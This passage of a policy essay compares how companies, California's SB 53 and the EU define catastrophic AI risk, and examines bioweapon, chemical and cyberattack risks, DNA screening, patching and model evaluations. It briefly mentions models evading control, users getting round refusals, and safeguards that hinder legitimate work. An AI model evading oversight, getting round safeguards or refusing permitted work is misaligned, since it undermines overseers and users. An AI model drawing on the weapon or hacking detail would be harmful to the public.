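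Meta has softened its language more visibly. It changed the heading for critical-risk models from "Stop development" in its first framework to "Develop with Mitigations", and the heading for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The rules have changed less than the headings. The first framework already allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations, and the current one allows it to continue only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But Meta has dropped an explicit promise to pause while it investigates whether other barriers would prevent the catastrophe. It has also replaced a rule limiting access to a small number of experts with a more general promise of heightened access controls.

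At the same time, Meta has widened the conditions that trigger these rules. Originally, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Now a model reaches it if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. More models could therefore reach the threshold, but reaching it no longer leads as clearly to a pause.

### California's single incident

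Some criteria are set by law, so companies can't change them as they can their own. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet this and other legal duties, gives the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". The statute itself counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

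The law covers an incident of this size only if a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. It excludes risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion is similar to the companies' "net new" criterion.

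California's floor of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage is far below OpenAI's own, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower floor has not led to much stricter thresholds. OpenAI's legal framework divides cyber capability into three tiers, and the top one repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cyber almost word for word. The top tier for chemical and biological weapons likewise repeats the Critical level for those weapons. A severity floor helps determine which subjects a company must consider, but the company still chooses how capable a model must be before stricter protections apply.

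The single-incident rule helps legislators limit "catastrophic" risk to the dangers the law was meant to address. If hundreds of millions of people use a product, unrelated accidents and crimes involving it could easily add up to more than 50 deaths. Without some limit, almost any popular AI model would carry a "catastrophic" risk.

Smaller incidents can still provide evidence, because the law covers the risk of a catastrophe even if none has happened. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However the court rules on that claim, if small failures share a cause, they can help regulators estimate the likelihood of a large one.

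### Europe's wider definition

The European Union relies on a broader idea of "systemic risk". Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
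- harmful manipulation.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights. For these risks, the Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and the harm need not come from a single incident. Providers weigh several features, such as whether a harm could develop faster than anyone could mitigate it, whether it could set off further harms and how hard it would be to reverse. They also consider whether a few actors or events could do disproportionate damage. This is close to concentration, but the Code counts it as a reason to include a risk, not as a requirement for every risk.

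Whether a framework covers harmful manipulation can depend on how it defines risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, partly because it did not fit the criteria, but the company covers manipulation in its legal framework. It has not set a threshold or defined capability tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand.

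### One event or 10,000

Suppose AI misuse causes 10,000 deaths and $200 billion in damage, either in a single event or in 10,000 separate events that each kill one person and cause $20 million in damage. Assume the harm meets all the other criteria, such as being net new, and that people could prevent most of the separate events by responding to the early ones.

| Definition | One event | 10,000 events |
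|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered | Total meets the floor, but the harm probably isn't "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| Meta's framework | Covered | Probably left to other processes, although Meta does list large-scale fraud |
| Frontier Model Forum | Covered | Total meets the floor, but the harm probably lacks the required speed or irreversibility |
| UK risk register | Catastrophic | No single event is catastrophic |
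| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered, because each event is far below the floor |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered | May be covered, depending on the features of the risk |

The company criteria and California's law mostly agree here, but for different reasons. OpenAI would exclude the 10,000 events because people have time to stop many of them. California would exclude them because each one is too small, and would do so even if nobody could stop any of them.

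California's rule also creates a sharp boundary. If the same damage were divided equally among 100 events, each would kill 100 people and cost $2 billion, which is enough to meet the rule's size threshold. None would meet it if there were 200 events, because each would kill exactly 50 people and cost exactly $1 billion. Society's ability to respond might be almost identical in the two cases.

Much therefore depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose that, within an hour, a hacked AI system gives a fatal dose to one patient in each of 10,000 hospitals. A regulator could reasonably treat the deaths as a single incident, since they have one cause and come too close together for anyone to intervene. If the same deaths were spread over five years, they would look more like separate incidents, and hospitals could prevent most of them by acting on the first few.

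But each hospital might see only one unexplained death, and nobody would connect the deaths until most of the patients had died. The case for prevention would then be nearly as strong as for the attack that lasts an hour. California's definition could still exclude these deaths if a regulator counted them separately, while Europe's could include them.

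## Biological and chemical weapons

Company frameworks and laws usually group biological and chemical weapons together, although the two do damage in very different ways. The argument for prevention is strongest for a biological agent that spreads from person to person, but even then its strength depends on how long vaccines and other defences take to arrive.

### Three kinds of attack

A chemical attack harms people near the release and then ends. Governments have carried out the worst ones, such as Iraq's 1988 attack on the town of Halabja, which killed thousands. Terrorists have done much less damage. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with trained chemists, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people.

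Some biological agents, such as anthrax, rarely or never pass from one person to another, so they mainly harm people exposed to the release. Illness usually takes days to develop, which gives doctors some time to treat people before they become sick. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, while thousands of others took antibiotics as a precaution.

The harm from a transmissible agent keeps growing after the attack, because each victim can infect others. One successful release could cause a pandemic.

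A chemical attack, an attack with an agent like anthrax, and the release of a transmissible agent can each be a single event, but the damage is concentrated only if one or a few events cause most of it. If AI helped many people carry out chemical attacks that each killed 20 people, the damage would be dispersed. The first attacks would prompt the police and chemical suppliers to act, which might prevent many of the later ones. The same is true of agents like anthrax, unless a few very large attacks caused most of the deaths. With a transmissible agent, one pandemic could easily do more damage than all the smaller attacks combined.

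Karnofsky grouped chemical and biological weapons in both of his proposed thresholds, but he based his damage estimate on a pandemic. He noted that the United Nations had linked COVID-19 to trillions of dollars in lost output, and concluded that an attack could plausibly cost as much or more. This is good evidence about transmissible agents but almost no evidence about chemical ones. A chemical attack might still cost more than $10 billion, his lower figure, but showing that would require a separate estimate.

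Karnofsky's first threshold concerns AI help for a novice with a college education, and his second concerns help for governments with moderate resources. The second is met if AI lets several such governments develop and use these weapons at least as well as a well-funded team of top experts could in 2023. Using AI might be easier and less risky for a secret programme than recruiting leading scientists. Karnofsky thought this could make war or an accidental release more likely, and that an engineered agent could do much more damage than a natural pandemic. Safeguards against governments would also have to be stronger than those against novices, since a state can put far more effort into stealing a model or getting round its refusals.

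### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can check whether a requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening can stop some attacks before anyone falls ill. It can do little about chemical weapons, which need separate controls on ingredients and on orders for chemical synthesis.

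Large suppliers have screened voluntarily since 2009, when they formed an industry consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one of the suppliers, explains that a company that skips screening may win business from those that don't, because screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. He wants the government to make screening compulsory. He also warns that most current systems look for resemblance to known threats, which will work less well as AI helps people design unfamiliar sequences.

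US policy on screening nucleic acid synthesis has developed slowly and with setbacks. The government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, it issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

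The replacement came 18 months later, on November 5, 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports the views of several biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency responsible would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though a determined attacker might still get around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover every way of making a dangerous pathogen.

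The policy also leaves out anyone without federal funding, which presumably includes most would-be terrorists. Suppliers that have to screen some customers may decide to screen them all, as Esvelt hopes. Otherwise Congress would have to extend the requirement to everyone else, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress already has the legislative text to do so. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all suppliers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

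Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security work, would count as success by 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting both targets would be a large improvement, but up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

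DNA-order screening is a useful test of Karnofsky's rule, which counts countermeasures that begin once people have seen the capability in a model. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If that date counts as the warning, the American response will take about 29 months to come fully into force and will cover only part of the market. Officials already knew how to screen DNA orders years before the warning. The delay came from politics and administration, so a better forecast of AI capabilities would not necessarily have shortened it.

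### After a release

Once a transmissible agent is spreading, the outcome depends on how quickly people can detect it, protect themselves and develop treatments and vaccines. The current goal is the 100 Days Mission, an international plan to have tests, drugs and vaccines ready within 100 days. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, explains in *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* that the count starts when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a global health emergency.

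For COVID-19, the WHO made that declaration on January 30, 2020. The times below run from then unless the table says otherwise.

| Countermeasure | Time taken for COVID-19 | Target in the 100 Days Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About seven weeks from the first known illnesses to the declaration | None, since the count starts at the declaration |
| Tests | A method within days of the genome's publication, but months to wide use | 100 days |
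| Protective equipment | Shortages in many countries a month after the declaration | None |
| Drugs | 138 days to show that an existing steroid saved lives, and 21 months to Britain's first antiviral pill | 100 days |
| Vaccines | 307 days to the first authorisation based on a large trial | 100 days |

Unlike the other items in this list, protective equipment can have almost no response lag. Masks work before anyone has identified the pathogen, so a government that has stockpiled enough good ones can hand them out on the first day.

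Countries had recorded about 280,000 deaths from COVID-19 by day 100, and about 1.5 million by the time Britain authorised that first vaccine in December 2020. A vaccine that met the target could therefore have arrived before most of those 1.5 million people died. But the recorded total eventually passed 7 million, so roughly four in five recorded deaths came after the first authorisation. The full response took much longer than 307 days because manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses and health services had to deliver them, while new variants spread.

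To estimate roughly what such delays cost, suppose a pandemic causes $10 trillion in losses, spread evenly over two years. Each day then costs about $14 billion, and the total passes $100 billion, Karnofsky's higher figure, in just over a week. A perfect remedy would arrive after $4.2 trillion in losses if it came on day 307, and after about $1.4 trillion if it came on day 100. Real losses are probably smaller at the start and larger later, which makes an early remedy more valuable than in this calculation. But meeting the 100-day target would still allow enough damage to justify some prevention.

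The target is also a long way off. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, judged it "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Funding had fallen again, most steeply for drugs, and few drug candidates were reaching the middle stages of testing. The United States had closed vaccine and antiviral programmes.

An Ebola outbreak in central Africa in 2026 tested these preparations. The cause was the rare Bundibugyo virus, which had circulated for "a couple of months" before laboratories identified it on May 15, according to Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew's *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*. Local laboratories had used tests for a different strain. The Telegraph India's *Faulty tests, funeral rituals fuel Ebola spread in Congo* reports that when those tests came back negative,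 officials set the samples aside.

After that, the response was fast by past standards. The WHO declared an emergency 12 days after it first heard of the cases, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). The first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which was asking for another $128 million, so they had a reason to stress how much remained to be done. Even so, on day 100 there was no approved vaccine against the virus.

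The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus entered a trial of whether it prevents disease on November 30, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then, day 197 of the outbreak, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. It had confirmed 4,205 deaths by October 6, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), so more than 200 people were dying each week while there was no effective vaccine.

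However, the outbreak also shows how much people can do without a vaccine. Uganda had brought its cases under control by late August, with no new ones since July 16, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In Congo, health workers were trying to trace contacts in areas with armed conflict. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so it is much easier to contain than an airborne virus. A deliberately released airborne virus would leave less time for the same measures.

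Preparation also tends to be specific to the last disaster. Regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, three years after the West African epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). Many researchers doubted that it would work well against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola. An attacker could likewise use an agent that has no vaccine.

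### Evidence that AI raises the risk

Models now do better than many virologists on written questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help beginners do the work itself, in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials.

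Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) with internet only. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out that AI helped. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the tasks.

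There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large improvement.

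The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't show the worst case. Newer models make fewer errors, and users are getting better at questioning them. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that without being caught.

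The participants used several models, including GPT-5, released in August, and Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. The trial's results are compatible with both companies' decisions, because the companies acted on what they couldn't rule out. Such a decision is a precaution and doesn't establish that novices can now make weapons.

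In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its strongest model, without safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". A trial with novices is weak evidence against this stronger claim, because experts can spot a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills the novices lacked. But the judgement is the company's own, and secrecy makes it hard for others to check.

In an open letter, biologists, AI researchers and former White House officials called the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed", according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). That seems right for novices using mid-2025 models. There is more reason to worry about later models and more skilled users, but less public evidence about them.

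### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point to the difficulty of the practical work, which the trial confirms, and to past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite its money and scientists. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would not have needed a chatbot's help. If knowledge has seldom been the main obstacle, restricting what models say about biology will prevent few attacks, while it will certainly hinder doctors and biologists.

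The lack of a large attack so far provides limited reassurance, because the historical record is weak evidence about how often rare events happen. If nobody has started a pandemic on purpose in the past 50 years, we can rule out only an average rate above about 6 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. If such a pandemic cost $10 trillion, even a rate of 0.1 percent a year would mean an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The record is consistent with both rates, and AI may make it a worse guide to the future.

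Small changes in a low probability can also change the expected loss a lot. In the trial's pooled analysis, participants were an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence with AI. If the same ratio applied to the 0.1 percent rate, AI would add about $3 billion to the expected annual loss. Across the interval for the ratio, the change would range from a reduction of $3 billion to an increase of more than $13 billion. Success in a laboratory exercise is a poor substitute for success in an attack, so these figures only illustrate how much the expected loss depends on an effect that a trial of this size can't measure.

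A small chance of catastrophe isn't enough to justify restricting AI, because the same reasoning would justify restricting textbooks and university courses. Defenders of a capability threshold have to show that AI adds to the risk and that restricting it reduces that risk. For transmissible agents, a fairly small reduction would be enough to justify restrictions. Restrictions aimed at chemical attacks need better evidence, because the likely damage is much smaller and society would probably get a chance to respond to the first attack.

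The strongest objection is that money and effort would do more good elsewhere. Gronvall called DNA screening only one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. Screening also works against an attacker who uses a stolen model, a model with published weights or no AI at all. The open letter similarly said that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

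These measures would reduce the need for restrictions on AI models, but most aren't ready. The American screening policy won't be fully in force until October 2027, and developing a vaccine within 100 days is still a goal. Developers can restrict a model on the day they release it. That is a good reason to restrict help with transmissible agents now and loosen the restrictions as the other defences improve.

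## Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are harder to classify than biological weapons. Engineers can fix the flaw that let an attacker in, and one fix protects every computer that installs it. Software owners can also use the same AI as the attackers to find flaws first. Both facts suggest that society can counter cyberattacks after they begin. But a fix doesn't protect computers that haven't installed it, and at least one attack has done billions of dollars of damage within hours.

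### From flaw to fix

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. To close one, someone must discover the flaw and report it to whoever maintains the software, the maintainer must write a fix (a patch), and every user must install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update before attackers learn them.

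Installing patches seems to be the slowest step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the serious flaws the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found in 2026 took two weeks on average to patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. The 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those already used in attacks, down from 38 percent. One reason is that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform. Verizon's data covers incidents up to October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers.

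Attackers have become faster. Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch existed. In 2018, they did so an average of 63 days after a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a less alarming number. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which tracks which flaws attackers use. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The two estimates differ partly because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower an average but hardly affect a median. Mandiant also counts from the release of the patch, while Garrity counts from the public listing of the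 flaw. Both figures exclude the great majority of flaws, which no attacker is known to have used.

If attackers strike before a patch exists, installing patches faster won't help. Defenders have to find the flaw before attackers do or limit how far an intruder can get. But in Garrity's data, attackers were using only about 23 percent of the exploited flaws by the day those flaws were published. For the rest, users had at least some time to respond.

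The American government is trying to get patches installed faster. In June 2026, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws first, partly because AI may leave defenders less time (CISA, 2026). The shortest deadline is three days, according to Tenable, a security company. The order doesn't bind hospitals, water companies or anyone else outside the federal government.

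### Ransomware and NotPetya

Most cybercrime spreads its damage across many separate victims. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, played a part in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study, but each attack usually hits one organisation. Victims have a strong reason to prepare, and 69 percent of them did not pay. Kutscher says criminals have adapted by attacking backups and the systems companies need to rebuild. As with payment fraud, countermeasures help but do not end the problem.

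A single cyberattack can do widespread damage when thousands of organisations depend on the same software, or when one target, such as an electricity grid, serves millions of people. The usual benchmark is NotPetya, an attack in June 2017. Hackers whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread on its own to companies around the world within hours and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Much of the damage was reversible. The shipping company Maersk, for example, reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days.

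NotPetya came after a clear warning. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw more than three months earlier, and in May an attack called WannaCry had used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch. NotPetya also took passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones, so a company could lose much of its network because of a few machines it had missed.

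Even NotPetya was fairly small by the standards of company frameworks. Its cost only just reaches the lower of Karnofsky's two damage figures. An attack would have to cost at least 20 times as much to reach OpenAI's minimum for economic damage.

Karnofsky conceded that the case for very high damages is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other risks. He noted that major attacks have cost tens of billions of dollars in some years, but many years had none, and the trend seemed to be downward. Developers might also be the main users of AI that finds software flaws, and an attacker needs much more than a flaw to do serious damage. But he thought that many valuable flaws found at once could overwhelm the people who write patches, and that short-term losses could be large even if defenders eventually caught up. He also noted that some harm is hard to price. When hackers stole personnel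 records from the US government, the most important damage was arguably to American covert operations in China.

Attacks on power and water systems could cost much more than NotPetya. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within hours by operating switches manually. Recovery would be much slower if an attack destroyed equipment, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Plant operators also tend to patch slowly because installing a patch may mean stopping the plant. Karnofsky worried that AI could let a moderately funded government carry out coordinated attacks of this kind, which would otherwise require a much stronger intelligence service. Nobody has yet carried out such attacks on a large scale, so estimates of the damage are largely guesses.

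### What tests of the models show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by May a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed AISI's other simulation, which involves industrial control systems and which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

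OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly to the original Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests. AISI believes such abilities increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't avoid these abilities just by not training a model to hack.

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether a new, faster trend has begun.

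The simulated networks had no active defenders to detect the model and shut it out, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra used harder targets. In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical cyber level. Using benchmarks and assessments by outside or in-house experts, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both built to resist attack, and develop working attacks that exploited those flaws. This is stronger evidence of danger than success on an undefended network. But OpenAI was assessing its own model, and breaking into a secure browser is different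 from defeating an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

### Giving defenders a head start

Restricted release combines prevention with response. The developer withholds a model from the public but lets selected defenders use it to find and fix flaws. The defenders' work is a response, although it begins before any attack. The approach works if users install patches for the important flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

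Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare providers, from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

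At that point Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's head start over its closest rival was shorter, since GPT-5.5 had already done about as well in AISI's tests. The time defenders had also depended on the safeguards of rival models and on when comparable open-weight models would appear. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its filters on security tasks, later in June.

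By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed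 more time to write patches.

Most of the backlog remained after nearly five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings of every severity, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. The dashboard had listed 97 on May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), so maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month. Another 2,096 flaws in the ledger had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed fix. At the same pace, fixing those alone would take well over a year, and users would still have to install the patches.

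Companies fixing their own code can move faster than volunteers who maintain software for others. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Companies have a stronger incentive because repairing their own systems spares them losses, while volunteers fix flaws for everyone who uses their software, often without pay. The same difference in incentives helped explain why banks did more about fraud than online platforms did.

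Nobody has yet shown that the head start prevented attacks. Garrity found that 126 of the flaws Anthropic reported had led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that attackers had used only one of these. Defenders may have patched the others in time, or attackers may have had little use for them. Where both severity ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

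The security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical too. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos achieved less, because attackers could find many of the same flaws with another model. Anthropic says it keeps details secret because publishing them too early would put users at risk. In May, it relaxed its confidentiality rules so that partners could share what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

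OpenAI restricted less of its model. It planned to make Astra widely available and hold back only the most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get those first, and other defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme. In its September announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many testers there would be, when the restriction would end or how many flaws had been fixed. It mentioned two newly discovered flaws that it was reporting. This is too little information to judge whether defenders gained useful time.

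Ordinary users could still try to get round Astra's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring add protection, including against attacks the model starts without instructions. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work at launch.

### The long run and the transition

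The case for optimism is that a program has a finite number of flaws. Attackers can't use a flaw again once everyone has installed the fix, and developers can scan new code before they release it. Anthropic expects powerful models to make software much safer eventually, but warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Garrity thinks the evidence so far falls short of the hype, and that for now, giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

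Defenders may never run out of flaws to find, because developers keep writing new code. Searching that code also costs money. Mythos Preview's results in AISI's simulations kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit AISI tested. On Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Drew Breunig argues that to secure a system, defenders must therefore spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Defenders can share the cost, since one search can protect every user of a program, but attackers can choose the programs that defenders have checked least.

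Patches can also put users who are slow to install them in more danger. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose an organisation has to patch 16 such flaws in a year and takes 43 days to patch each one, in line with the medians in Verizon's study. If attackers need 30 days to start using a flaw after its patch appears, the organisation is exposed for 13 days per flaw, or 208 days summed over all 16.

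If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the total rises to 640. To bring it back to 208, the organisation would have to install every patch within 16 days, or within 9.5 days if the number of flaws also doubled. The attackers' times are invented, but the example shows how a surge of discoveries could make fast organisations safer and slow ones less safe.

In early 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10 percent, to 495, according to Garrity. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a similar number to 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40 percent in the second quarter. Both companies sell security products, and attackers may take years to use a published flaw, so these numbers can't settle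 the dispute.

To test whether flaws are running out, researchers could wait until a program's owners have fixed everything one model found, then scan it again with the same model and with a stronger one. Counting flaws in successive versions isn't enough, because the count also depends on the model used. Firefox's total jumped because Mozilla switched to a better model. If stronger models find few new serious flaws in well-checked programs, the optimists are probably right about the long run.

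To judge how dangerous the transition is, researchers would need to know what share of vulnerable computers remain unpatched after 7, 30 and 90 days, with separate figures for hospitals, power and water systems. They would also need to track the flaws that AI finds for at least a year and record whether attackers used each one before or after its patch appeared. AISI plans to test models against defended networks, which would show how much protection remains when patches are late.

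The case for a capability threshold depends most on the size of the largest attacks. If AI leads to more ransomware but no single attack costs much more than NotPetya, faster patching and better policing may be enough. If tests and real incidents suggest that one attack could disable power or water for millions of people for weeks, developers have a much stronger reason to restrict the capability until operators secure those systems.

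## Persuasion and harms that build up gradually

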